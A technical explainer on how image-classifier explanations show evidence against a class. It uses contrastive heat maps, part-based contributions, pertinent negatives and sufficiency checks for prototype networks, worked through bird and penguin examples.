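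By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only 0.6 of the rival's score, so it does not give a true margin. For the wing, this gives −0.6 − 0.6 × (−4.2) = 1.92. Adding 2 to both wing terms changes the result to 1.4 − 0.6 × (−2.2) = 2.72 but leaves the decision the same. Such a shift cancels only if the weights on the rivals add up to 1.

Comparing a class with a single rival can also miss evidence for a third class. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes a photograph in which the bird's head supported both the model's first choice, the groove-billed ani, and its third choice, the shiny cowbird. The head supported the cowbird more, but a comparison of the top two classes could not show this. The maps for the top two classes were exact opposites, because each class was the other's rival.

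Another mistake is to read a class's margin over one rival as a change in the class's probability. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained a model on nearly four million births in the United States, with survival and 11 categories of death as the classes. The usual chart measures every class against one base class, here survival. All 11 curves fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death". The curves showed the margins correctly, but a class's margin over survival can rise while its probability falls. Suppose that at a low birthweight the probability of survival drops from 0.99 to 0.60, and that of a fatal accident from 0.0010 to 0.0008. A fatal accident is then less likely, but its odds relative to survival have risen by about a third.

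Zhang, Tan and colleagues corrected the chart by adding the same shift to every class's curve for a given feature, so that a curve rises only where the average predicted probability of its class rises. This did not change the predictions. The new curves showed that the smallest babies had a lower risk of dying in accidents and a much higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth.

### Several rivals

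IsoPartFormer's explanations compare the predicted class with the mean of the next three classes. For part i, the contribution is

rᵢ = (term for the predicted class) − (mean of the terms for the next three classes)

Tomczyk and colleagues treat the terms for pairs of parts the same way, so all contributions add up exactly to the margin over the rivals' mean score. A shift common to all the class scores cancels because each of the three rivals has a weight of one third.

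In the blackbird example, suppose the other two rivals are the bronzed cowbird and the rusty blackbird, with wing terms of −2.0 and −1.0.

| Rival | Wing term | Wing's contribution, Brewer's over this rival |
|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Bronzed cowbird | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Rusty blackbird | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Mean of the three | −2.4 | +1.8 |

The wing's contribution falls from 3.6 to 1.8, although the photograph and the model are the same. Both figures are correct, but 1.8 understates the wing's importance for a reader who wants to know why the bird is not a red-winged blackbird. It could also come from either a moderate advantage over all three rivals or a large advantage over one. In the worst case, a part that contributes +3.0 against one rival and −3.0 against another has an average contribution of zero.

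The total can mislead in the same way. If the second class trails the first by only 0.1 and the next two each trail the first by 10, the decision is nearly a tie, but the margin over the mean of the three rivals is 6.7. Listing the margin over each rival beside the margin over the mean would prevent this.

Averaging over more classes makes the comparison less informative. Wang and Wang compared each bird species with the mean of the other 199 and got almost the same maps as Grad-CAM gives for one class alone. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and got the same result. The mean of the other classes' maps must therefore have been small, which suggests that these ordinary networks had little common shift to remove. The more practical problem for these networks is that single-class maps include evidence shared by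 a few similar species.

Wang and Wang's own solution weights each rival in proportion to its probability, so the closest rival counts most but the others still count. If pₖ is the probability of the class being explained, the weight of rival j is αⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₖ), and the weights add up to 1. If the three rivals in the table have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weighted mean is −3.22, and the wing's contribution is −0.6 + 3.22, or about 2.6.

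These weights follow from softmax. When the class scores change by small amounts Δz, the probability of class k changes by approximately

Δpₖ ≈ pₖ(1 − pₖ) [Δzₖ − Σⱼ αⱼ Δzⱼ]

where the sum runs over the rivals. The bracket is the weighted comparison, so it is positive exactly when the change makes class k more probable. Zhang, Tan and colleagues imposed a similar condition on average over many cases, whereas the weighted comparison meets it for each image. The formula holds only for small changes, because a large one, such as hiding the wing, would also change the weights. The factor in front of the bracket also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, so raw sensitivities of the probability can look negligible for a confident prediction.

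Wang and Wang tested whether regions with positive values count for a class and regions with negative values count against it. From the dataset of 200 bird species, they used photographs for which the model gave its second choice a probability above 10%. They made Grad-CAM maps for that second choice, keeping the negative values, and blurred either the negative or the positive regions. They then measured the second choice's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own code.

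| Regions left unblurred | One class alone | Weighted comparison | One class alone (repeat) | Weighted comparison (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Positive regions | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Negative regions | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With the single-class maps, the second choice gained both when the researchers kept the regions marked as favouring it and when they kept those marked as opposing it. With the weighted comparison, keeping the two kinds of region had opposite effects. The measure compares two classes, which favours maps designed for that purpose, but readers also have this comparison in mind when they take a sign as evidence about the decision.

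A second experiment separated the two meanings. Wang and Wang slightly altered the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction that, according to each kind of explanation, should help the correct class. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment, changes based on the single-class explanation or the mean over all classes raised the class's score. Changes based on the comparison with the top rival or the weighted comparison raised the class's probability and the model's accuracy.

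### An average image

The other kind of comparison keeps the class fixed and changes the image. A part's contribution is then its term in this photograph minus its average term over a reference group of photographs. *DiffCAM* (2025) describes a heat map method based on this idea. The reference group can be all the other classes, a single class or any chosen set of examples, including images of the same class.

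The choice of comparison group can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the average wing term for "red-winged blackbird" is −0.9 over photographs of red-winged blackbirds and −4.5 over photographs of all species. The plain wing's −4.2 is then −3.3 relative to the first group and +0.3 relative to the second. The plain wing looks much less like a red-winged blackbird's than that species' wings usually do, but slightly more like one than the average bird's wing does.

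Such a comparison measures how unusual a part is, so it can miss a part that is decisive but typical. If the wing contributes +3.4 on average to the margin of "Brewer's blackbird" over "red-winged blackbird" in photographs of Brewer's blackbirds, this bird's +3.6 is only 0.2 above the average, even though the wing is still decisive. Comparing images for one class also removes a common shift only if the shift is the same in every image. Using contributions to a margin, as in this calculation, removes the shift whether or not it varies between images.

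Some methods use a blank image as the reference, but what counts as blank can depend on how the model encodes pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports a test with two handwritten-digit networks that gave identical outputs, although one took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The test included integrated gradients, which adds up a score's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The two networks' explanations differed when the reference was all zeros, which means black for the first network and white for the second, but agreed when the reference was a black image for both.

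## Displaying evidence against a class

The plain wing contributes −3.6 to the margin of "red-winged blackbird" over "Brewer's blackbird". To use that number, a reader has to see the minus sign, the class used for comparison and the kind of wing that would have counted toward "red-winged blackbird". Many displays leave out at least one of these. A feature missing from the photograph is even harder to display, because no pixel corresponds to it.

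### Lists of matches and positive heat maps

ProtoPNet explains a decision with a list that pairs regions of the photograph with the training patches they resemble and gives the similarity of each pair. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a clay-colored sparrow's head matches the head prototype of its own species with a similarity of 3.954 and that of a Brewer's sparrow with 1.447. At the starting weight of −0.5, the resemblance to a Brewer's sparrow would subtract about 0.7 from the score for "clay-colored sparrow". A list of the clay-colored sparrow's own best matches would show which patches the model found similar but omit this subtraction.

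A list can also present a missing feature as a match. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net explains a class by taking every prototype whose weight for that class exceeds a threshold and marking the region where the prototype matches best. A best match exists even when nothing in the photograph fits well. A display that used only this rule to explain "red-winged blackbird" would therefore mark a region for the red shoulder patch even on a plain-winged bird. Readers could tell that the patch was missing only if the display showed a low presence score beside the region.

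The order of the rows also matters. Saralajew and colleagues found average PIP-Net weights of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a blue jay prototype with a presence score of 0.5 adds 7.1 to its class, while a green jay prototype with a score of 0.7 adds 6.1. A list ordered by similarity would put the green jay's prototype first, although the blue jay's adds more.

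Some lists use measured effects instead of similarities, which solves the ordering problem but can still leave out opposing evidence. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 part concepts, then removes one concept at a time and measures how far the predicted class's score drops. The four concepts with the largest drops make up 56–100% of all the positive drops. A concept whose removal raises the score is evidence against the class, but it isn't counted in this percentage, so four concepts could account for all the positive drops even if a fifth almost changed the decision.

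Heat maps that discard negative values have a similar gap. On a Grad-CAM map, a wing that counts against "red-winged blackbird" looks the same as a patch of sky that had no effect. Finding the wing highlighted on the map for "Brewer's blackbird" would not establish how it affected "red-winged blackbird", since a part can support both species.

A signed map uses one colour for evidence in favour of a class and another for evidence against it. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) tested such a map on ImageNet photographs by gradually removing the regions marked as negative. The average probability of the predicted class rose, as expected if those regions were evidence against it. This supports the signs on average, though not for every region of every photograph. A signed map also shows only where the opposing evidence is. If a bird's shoulder is marked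 as negative, the evidence against the class could be the shoulder's colour, shape or feather pattern.

### Signed bars and percentages

A bar chart with a zero line can show the direction and size of each part's contribution. For the margin of "red-winged blackbird" over "Brewer's blackbird", the head and the body would each have a bar of +0.2 and the wing a bar of −3.6, for a total of −3.2. The chart needs a title that names both classes. If the title were only "red-winged blackbird", a reader could mistake the −3.6 for a change in that class's own score or probability.

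IsoPartFormer displays contributions as percentages. Tomczyk and colleagues divide each contribution by the sum of all the contributions' absolute values, so the percentages add up to 100, ignoring their signs. For the blackbird, the absolute values add up to 4.0, which gives 5% for the head, 5% for the body and −90% for the wing.

These percentages make it easy to compare parts within one photograph, but they do not show how close the decision was. If every contribution were a tenth as large, the percentages would be the same, but the margin would shrink from −3.2 to −0.32 and the odds in favour of "Brewer's blackbird" would fall from about 25 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. Printing the margin next to the percentages would solve this. The signs are essential because without them a contested decision, with parts at +60% and −40%, would look like two reasons for the same class.

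Percentages can help locate the source of an error. In one of Tomczyk and colleagues' examples, the model mistakes a common tern for an elegant tern. The body accounts for more than half of the total evidence, and the pairs of parts count slightly against "elegant tern". In another, the model mistakes a Boeing 747-300 for a 747-200, a variant that differs mainly in the length of its upper deck. Most of the evidence comes from the front of the fuselage, which includes the upper deck, and the two parts of the tail together add only 7%.

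IsoPartFormer also shows each part beside the two most similar parts from training images of the predicted class. This helps a reader check why the model chose that class, but is less useful for finding out why it rejected another. For the plain-winged bird, the display would show two plain wings of Brewer's blackbirds and no red shoulder patch. To explain the rejection of "red-winged blackbird", the display has to include a wing from that species too.

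### Features that are not in the image

Heat maps and bars for parts work for the plain wing because it is visible. The missing red patch has no pixels of its own, so there is nowhere on a heat map to mark its absence. An explanation that compares the image with an average image can still assign a number to that absence.

One solution is to draw the missing feature into the image. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call such a feature a pertinent negative, a term from medicine and criminology. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. In an image, the pertinent negative is the smallest addition that would change the predicted class. For a handwritten 3, it was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the digit into a 5.

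To find it, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for an addition δ to the image x that minimises

c · max(z₀ − z₁, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Here z₀ is the original class's score for the altered image, and z₁ is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls as z₁ rises relative to z₀, until z₁ exceeds z₀ by κ. The two middle terms keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic images, so the last term penalises additions that look unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

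A pertinent negative is an absence that supports the predicted class. The missing line supports "3", and the missing red patch supports "Brewer's blackbird". These absences also count against "5" and "red-winged blackbird", respectively, so a display has to show which class each sign applies to.

The method needs a way to represent absence. In the handwritten digits, black pixels mean no ink. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as the absence of a signal. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, object that black pixels can carry meaning in natural images, so it is unclear whether a model is using the black pixels or the absence of something else. This objection would apply to a blackbird, whose dark feathers are part of the evidence.

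Hesse and colleagues look for the missing feature in other photographs instead. They say that a unit in a network, or a class output, encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. This requires a negative connection from the concept and some other source of activation, so that there is something to suppress. For example, suppose the score of "Brewer's blackbird" is

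8 × (glossy head) − 6 × (red shoulder patch)

with each feature scored from 0 to 1. On the plain-winged bird, the patch scores 0 and contributes 0, so an explanation of "Brewer's blackbird" highlights only the head. On a photograph of a red-winged blackbird where the patch scores 0.9, the patch contributes −5.4 to the same class. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions, the numbers that say how much each pixel contributed, for a class on images of other classes. They call these non-target attributions. A negative value reveals a feature whose absence helps the class.

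They first tested this on a small network they built by hand to detect left-to-right motion. One output added the evidence for rightward motion and subtracted the evidence for leftward motion. On a sequence with only rightward motion, integrated gradients highlighted that motion but could not reveal the subtraction. On a sequence with motion in both directions, it gave the leftward motion a negative value for the same output.

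Another small network learned to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its weights confirmed that green lowered the score of the "no green pixel" class. Ordinary attributions for that class highlighted pixels of other colours, while non-target attributions gave the green pixel a negative value. Hesse and colleagues also tried an older method that looks for a region to swap between two images. It identified the green pixel but could not show whether its presence or absence mattered.

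For networks trained on ImageNet, they used a related technique to search for the image patches that activate a unit least. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the unit's average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
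|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones in the two convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet-50), and somewhat more in the vision transformer. Since Hesse and colleagues had selected these patches for their low activation, the experiment mainly shows that the suppression carries over to other images. It does not measure how often such units determine the predicted class. In three examples from ResNet-50, features of one class suppressed units that responded to a similar class. For instance, a unit that responded to Border Collies had low activations for patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed.

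The experiment with the clearest practical consequence used photographs of skin lesions. In a public dataset, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this association by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They then trained a network in three ways and measured its accuracy, averaged across the two classes and five training runs.

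| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty if the patch supports "benign" | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Same penalty, plus one if the patch counts against "malignant" | 89% | 59% | 81% |

The usual correction penalises a network for treating the patch as evidence for "benign". With this penalty alone, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. It had apparently also learned to treat the patch as evidence against "malignant". Penalising this as well raised the figure to 43%. On images without patches, the network then matched one trained on unbiased data, at 81%. It still missed more than half of the malignant lesions that had a patch, although Hesse and colleagues describe it as largely debiased.

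The added penalty roughly doubled the computing resources needed for training. Non-target attributions alone don't prove that a network uses the absence of a feature, because attribution methods can be noisy. These attributions describe how a class output responds to features in other photographs. To apply the result to the plain-winged bird, someone would still have to check that the bird lacks the red patch and that adding one would lower the score for "Brewer's blackbird".

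### Naming a missing feature and showing it elsewhere

Words can describe something missing from the photograph. Concept bottleneck models make this easy because they predict named concepts, such as "red shoulder patch", and then compute the class scores from those predictions. A display can list "NOT red shoulder patch" as a reason for "Brewer's blackbird".

A "NOT" label can be ambiguous. Suppose a model scores concepts relative to their average, so that a missing patch scores −1 and a visible one +1, and gives the patch a weight of −3 for "Brewer's blackbird". A missing patch then adds 3 to the class score, and a visible one subtracts 3. If "NOT" marks a negative concept score, it appears only when the patch is missing. If it marks a negative weight, it appears in both cases, even though the patch raises the class score in one and lowers it in the other. The display should state whether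 the model detected the concept and, separately, whether this raised or lowered the class score.

A "NOT" label may also describe a pattern that the network does not use. Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled a network's internal units with logical expressions, including NOT, by comparing the regions where a unit was active with the regions where a concept appeared. Hesse and colleagues checked whether concepts labelled NOT suppressed the units. In VGG19, the units' average activation was 2.51 on patches containing such a concept and 2.53 on random patches. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. The concepts did not suppress the units, even though the units were active where the concepts were missing.

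Written explanations of bird classifications raise the same problem. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) describes a system that explains why a bird does not belong to another species. It collects noun phrases from descriptions of that species and uses a separate checker to find one that does not fit the photograph. The checker's training examples rely on the assumption that most visual attributes exclude one another, so a bird with a red eye can't have a black one. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) similarly looks for the attributes of the other species that fit the photograph least. Both methods can produce a sensible sentence about a missing red patch, but neither establishes that the classifier used the patch.

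A reader who has never seen a red-winged blackbird may also need a picture of the missing feature. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLUENT, which combines rules written by experts with reference images. In the main example, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee because it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, and lacks a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT highlights the green colour and the pollen in the photograph of this bee, and highlights examples of the fuzzy body and the dense hair in photographs of other bees.

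FLUENT builds this display in three steps:

1. Separate predictors estimate whether each concept is present. FLUENT combines their outputs with the classifier's label, taking into account how often each predictor makes mistakes, and selects the expert rule with the most support.
2. For each concept that the rule requires, it covers one square of the photograph at a time and highlights the square whose removal leaves the concept's score lowest.
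3. For each concept that the rule excludes, it finds the most similar reference image containing the concept and highlights the concept there in the same way.

Suppose the rule for "Brewer's blackbird" is "glossy head and no red patch", and the rule for "red-winged blackbird" is "glossy head and red patch". The classifier predicts "Brewer's blackbird", which it does for 90% of Brewer's blackbirds and 10% of red-winged blackbirds. The patch predictor finds no patch, which happens for 95% of birds without one and 20% of birds with one. If half of all birds have a patch, the Brewer's blackbird rule scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.43 and the red-winged blackbird rule scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. The calculation omits the head because it affects both scores equally. FLUENT selects the rule for "Brewer's blackbird" with 98% confidence.

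None of these numbers depends on how the classifier reached its label. FLUENT would have given the same explanation if the classifier had relied on the absence of reeds in the background. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule interprets the predictions in the field's terms and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. The highlights likewise reflect the concept predictors, which are separate from the classifier's final step.

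The selected rule can belong to a different class from the classifier's label. Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 networks on 600 photographs of bees from three groups. With one network, the classifier's label was correct for 99.7% of the photographs, but the rule's label for only 85.8%. For at least 14% of the photographs, FLUENT therefore explained a correct label with a rule for another group. Its average confidence was 97%. Across the 12 networks, the rule's accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 98.2% and was always lower than the classifier's.

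Even these figures may be too favourable, because Mirhaji and colleagues had also used every test photograph to estimate the predictors' error rates. They judged the rules against a fixed list of concepts for each group, without checking whether those features were visible in each photograph. A bee facing away from the camera could therefore count as having a feature that the photograph did not show.

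### The blackbird explanation

A display can combine FLUENT's reference images with the contributions of a part-based model. The example below answers the question "Why Brewer's blackbird rather than red-winged blackbird?" A real display would use photographs instead of the descriptions. A minus sign means the part counts against "red-winged blackbird" in this comparison.

| Part in this photograph | Reference: red-winged blackbird | Reference: Brewer's blackbird | Contribution to red-winged over Brewer's |
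|---|---|---|---|
| Head, visible | Glossy black head | Glossy black head | +0.2 |
| Body, visible | Black body | Black body | +0.2 |
| Wing, visible and plain | Black wing with a red shoulder patch | Plain dark wing | −3.6 |
| Total | | | −3.2 |

The −3.6 applies to the whole wing. The reference images suggest that the missing red patch is responsible, but the cause could be another difference, such as the wing's shape. A caption should therefore read "the wing counts against red-winged blackbird; that species' reference wing has a red patch". Supporting the stronger claim "the missing red patch lowered the score by 3.6" would require an experiment that changes only the patch.

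If a branch hid the wing, the row should show "hidden" next to the wing's contribution. Otherwise, readers could take IsoPartFormer's contribution of zero to mean that the wing fits both species equally well.

### Whether to use negative evidence at all

Some researchers prefer explanations without evidence against a class. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Chen and colleagues considered negative reasoning unintuitive for people. Chen's group trained ProtoPNet to rely on it less. PIP-Net allows no negative weights. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) states that this restriction is meant to support case-based reasoning, in which resemblance to a known case can only add evidence for a class.

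In a related argument, Dhurandhar and colleagues say that someone who asks why a model chose a class mainly wants evidence for it, and that evidence against it is interesting but secondary. Their pertinent negatives fit this preference because they present the absence of a feature as support for the chosen class. The argument is weaker for someone who contests a decision and asks why the model rejected another class.

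Saralajew and colleagues take the opposite view, citing cognitive science research by Hsu and colleagues (2017) as the inspiration for Classification-by-Components. One of their examples is the vermilion flycatcher, a small red bird that resembles a cardinal. Their model recognises it partly by its pointed beak and partly by the absence of the cardinal's broad beak, which are reasons a birdwatcher might well give.

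They also argue that negative reasoning improves accuracy. As with birds, their model beat PIP-Net on photographs of cars (93.0% against 88.2%) and of cats and dogs (93.9% against 92.0%). Without negative reasoning, its accuracy fell to 25.3% and 69.5%, but its limits on positive weights may explain much of the drop, as they may for birds. NP-ProtoPNet, a later variant of ProtoPNet, also uses negative reasoning to improve classification, according to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022).

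This dispute is about model design and does not settle what an explanation should display. If a trained model subtracts 3.6 from a class's score because of a wing, an explanation that omits the subtraction is less faithful, even if people find negative numbers unintuitive. Excluding negative weights does not remove the need to display evidence against a class, because a missing patch can still decide PIP-Net's choice.

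### Studies with people

Experiments can test whether people find negative evidence confusing. HIVE, a protocol that Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2022, tests visual explanations with two tasks. In the agreement task, people judge whether a model's prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for several classes and try to identify the correct one.

Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both tasks for a pilot study with 33 participants. They compared IsoPartFormer with Grad-CAM and two other part-based models for vision transformers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. The ProtoViT display matches squares in the photograph with squares in training images, and the PDiscoFormer display colours the parts by the strength of their evidence. Each participant completed three trials per method in each task, which gave 99 responses per method and task. The researchers hid the names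 of the species so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In the distinction task, participants chose among four explanations, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | IsoPartFormer | Grad-CAM | ProtoViT | PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true species | 43.4% | 40.4% | 39.4% | 25.3% |
| p-value for the difference from IsoPartFormer | – | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Picked the true species when the model was right | 57.1% | 49.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
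| Picked the true species when the model was wrong | 30.0% | 32.0% | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Picked the model's own choice | 51.5% | 38.4% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| Confidence when right / wrong (1 to 4) | 2.95 / 2.32 | 2.70 / 2.34 | 2.51 / 2.42 | 2.40 / 2.54 |
| Balanced accuracy in judging predictions | 53.4% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Wrong predictions recognised as wrong | 40.8% | 57.1% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

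Participants picked the true species three percentage points more often with IsoPartFormer than with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was statistically significant, and Tomczyk and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. IsoPartFormer's largest lead over Grad-CAM was in how often participants picked the model's choice, which suggests that its display may make the model easier to predict.

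Participants did better with Grad-CAM in the agreement task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect predictions, so guessing gives 50%. The 95% interval was 56% to 73% for Grad-CAM and 44% to 63% for IsoPartFormer, so the IsoPartFormer interval includes guessing. Participants also recognised fewer of the wrong predictions with IsoPartFormer. The results give no sign that evidence against a class helped them recognise these errors, although it should be useful for that purpose.

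The instructions may be part of the reason. They described IsoPartFormer's percentages as showing how much each part contributes and added that "higher percentages mean that the part has a greater influence on the decision." Someone following this literally could treat −40% as less influential than +5%. The instructions did not mention negative percentages or name the classes used for comparison. For Grad-CAM and PDiscoFormer, they described blue and purple as weaker evidence, with no colour for evidence against a class. The pilot therefore can't establish whether people understand negative evidence when someone explains it to them.

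Pardyl and colleagues tested whether people recognise a part, which they need to do before they can understand whether it counts for or against a class. They asked 120 people to rate how consistently a concept marked the same part and to find that part in a new image. Participants chose the correct region 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, a model that links its concepts to words. Guessing would give 25%.

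*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) describes an online study with 73 people that included near misses, examples that narrowly fail to belong to a concept. A red-winged blackbird would be a near miss for "Brewer's blackbird". Participants compared kinds of explanation for concepts such as family relationships and arches, and rated how helpful they were. Such ratings can show which explanations people prefer, but not whether people can use them to work out what a classifier did. Mirhaji and colleagues leave user studies of FLUENT to future work.

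A direct test would explain the signs to two groups of participants, then show both groups the same decisions, but include the negative contributions for only one group. Participants would then predict how each decision would change if the bird had a different wing. Their answers could be checked against the model, so the test would not depend on whether they found the explanation convincing.

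## Checking whether the parts shown are enough to settle the decision

An explanation can report every number correctly and still leave out something the decision depended on. It is sufficient if every image that fits it receives the same class. "Brewer's blackbird, because of the glossy head" fails this test because a red-winged blackbird also has a glossy head. The explanation leaves out that the bird has no red shoulder patch.

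### The penguin example

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented ProtoPNet that has two classes and five prototypes. The paper defines a prototype's activation as its highest similarity anywhere in an image. The example names the prototypes only to help the reader, because ProtoPNet does not name what it learns.

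| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

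The model classifies image A as a royal penguin. An explanation that lists only the most activated prototype would be "royal penguin, because of the royal beak". The same explanation fits image B, where the royal beak is still the best match, with an activation of 8, and the royal score is still 115. But the model classifies image B as an emperor penguin, because the emperor's beak and neck patch now match well. The explanation leaves out that the model classified image A as a royal penguin partly because the emperor's parts matched poorly.

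Someone who knows how the list was compiled can also infer that no unlisted prototype has a higher activation than the lowest one listed. With only the royal beak listed, each of the other four activations could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal penguin", the crests are at 0 and the other three are at 8, so the emperor wins by 216 to 120.

The explanation becomes sufficient to settle the decision when the next most activated prototype is added, which is the neck patch of the losing class, the emperor penguin. Its activation is 3, so the three unlisted activations can be at most 3 each, and the royal penguin still wins by 95 to 81 in the worst case.

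### From similarities to a guarantee

A network's latent representation of an image is the set of vectors that it computes from the pixels, which ProtoPNet then compares with its prototypes. Soria and colleagues define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about this representation that guarantees the prediction. If E is the set of facts and c is the predicted class, then

for every image x: if x satisfies E, the model assigns x to class c.

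Earlier abductive explanations of image classifiers used pixels as the facts. Finding these explanations takes heavy computation, and *FAME* (2026) presents the first approximate ones for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Similarities are easier to use as facts because only the last layer lies between them and the class scores.

To verify a candidate explanation, Soria and colleagues proceed as follows:

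1. For every prototype j, they work out the lowest and highest activation aⱼ that the explanation allows. For a listed activation, both equal the measured value.
2. For each rival class k, they write its lead over the predicted class c as a weighted sum, where w is a weight and b is a class's constant term, if it has one:

   zₖ − z_c = Σⱼ (wⱼₖ − wⱼ_c) aⱼ + (bₖ − b_c)

3. They insert the highest allowed activation wherever the prototype's weight is larger for the rival, and the lowest wherever it is larger for the predicted class. This gives the largest lead that the rival could have.
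4. If no rival's largest lead is above zero, the explanation guarantees the prediction.

Passing this check proves that the explanation is sufficient, but an explanation that fails may still be sufficient for all real images, because the worst case may combine activations that no photograph could produce. For example, the check may allow two nearly identical prototypes to have activations of 8 and 0 in the same image, which is impossible in practice.

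### Three ways to build the explanation

The top-k method extends the list that ProtoPNet already uses by adding prototypes from highest to lowest activation, as in the penguin example, until the check succeeds. Every unlisted activation lies between zero and the lowest listed one. This gives the shortest sufficient list in that order, though a list in another order could be shorter.

The other two methods use the positions of the prototypes. Each entry pairs one cell of the image with one prototype and gives the distance between them. Since the distances between prototypes are known, the triangle inequality bounds the cell's distance from every other prototype. Suppose a cell on the plain wing is 0.2 from the Brewer's blackbird wing prototype, which is 2.0 from the red-winged blackbird's. The cell must then be between 1.8 and 2.2 from the red-winged prototype, which gives a similarity of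 only 0.19 to 0.27. The explanation therefore needs no separate entry to show that this cell matches the red-winged prototype poorly. However, an activation is the largest similarity over the whole grid, so guaranteeing that it is low requires similar bounds for all the other cells.

The hypersphere method combines several distances for the same cell. Each distance places the cell's vector on a sphere around a prototype, and two distances place it where two spheres meet. If the prototypes are a distance D apart and the spheres have radii r₁ and r₂, the smallest ball containing the intersection has the radius

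r = (2/D) √[p(p − D)(p − r₁)(p − r₂)], where p = (D + r₁ + r₂)/2

Suppose two prototypes are 2 apart and a vector is 1.25 from each. Then r is 0.75, and the ball's centre is halfway between the prototypes. If a third prototype is 3 from that centre and equally far from the other two, its distance from the vector is between 2.25 and 3.75. The triangle inequality gives a wider range, from 1.91 to 4.41. Each additional known distance shrinks the ball or leaves it unchanged.

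With both methods, Soria and colleagues add pairs until the check succeeds, then try removing them one at a time. They keep only the pairs whose removal would break the guarantee. A different, smaller set may still exist.

### How long sufficient explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of entries, which are prototypes for the top-k method and pairs for the triangle method. The triangle results come from five random images per class, except on CIFAR-10.

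| Dataset | Grid | Top-k, correct | Top-k, incorrect | Triangle, correct | Triangle, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4 × 4 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 1 × 1 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 1 × 1 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 4 × 4 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 7 × 7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
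| Cars | 7 × 7 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds (200 species) | 7 × 7 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

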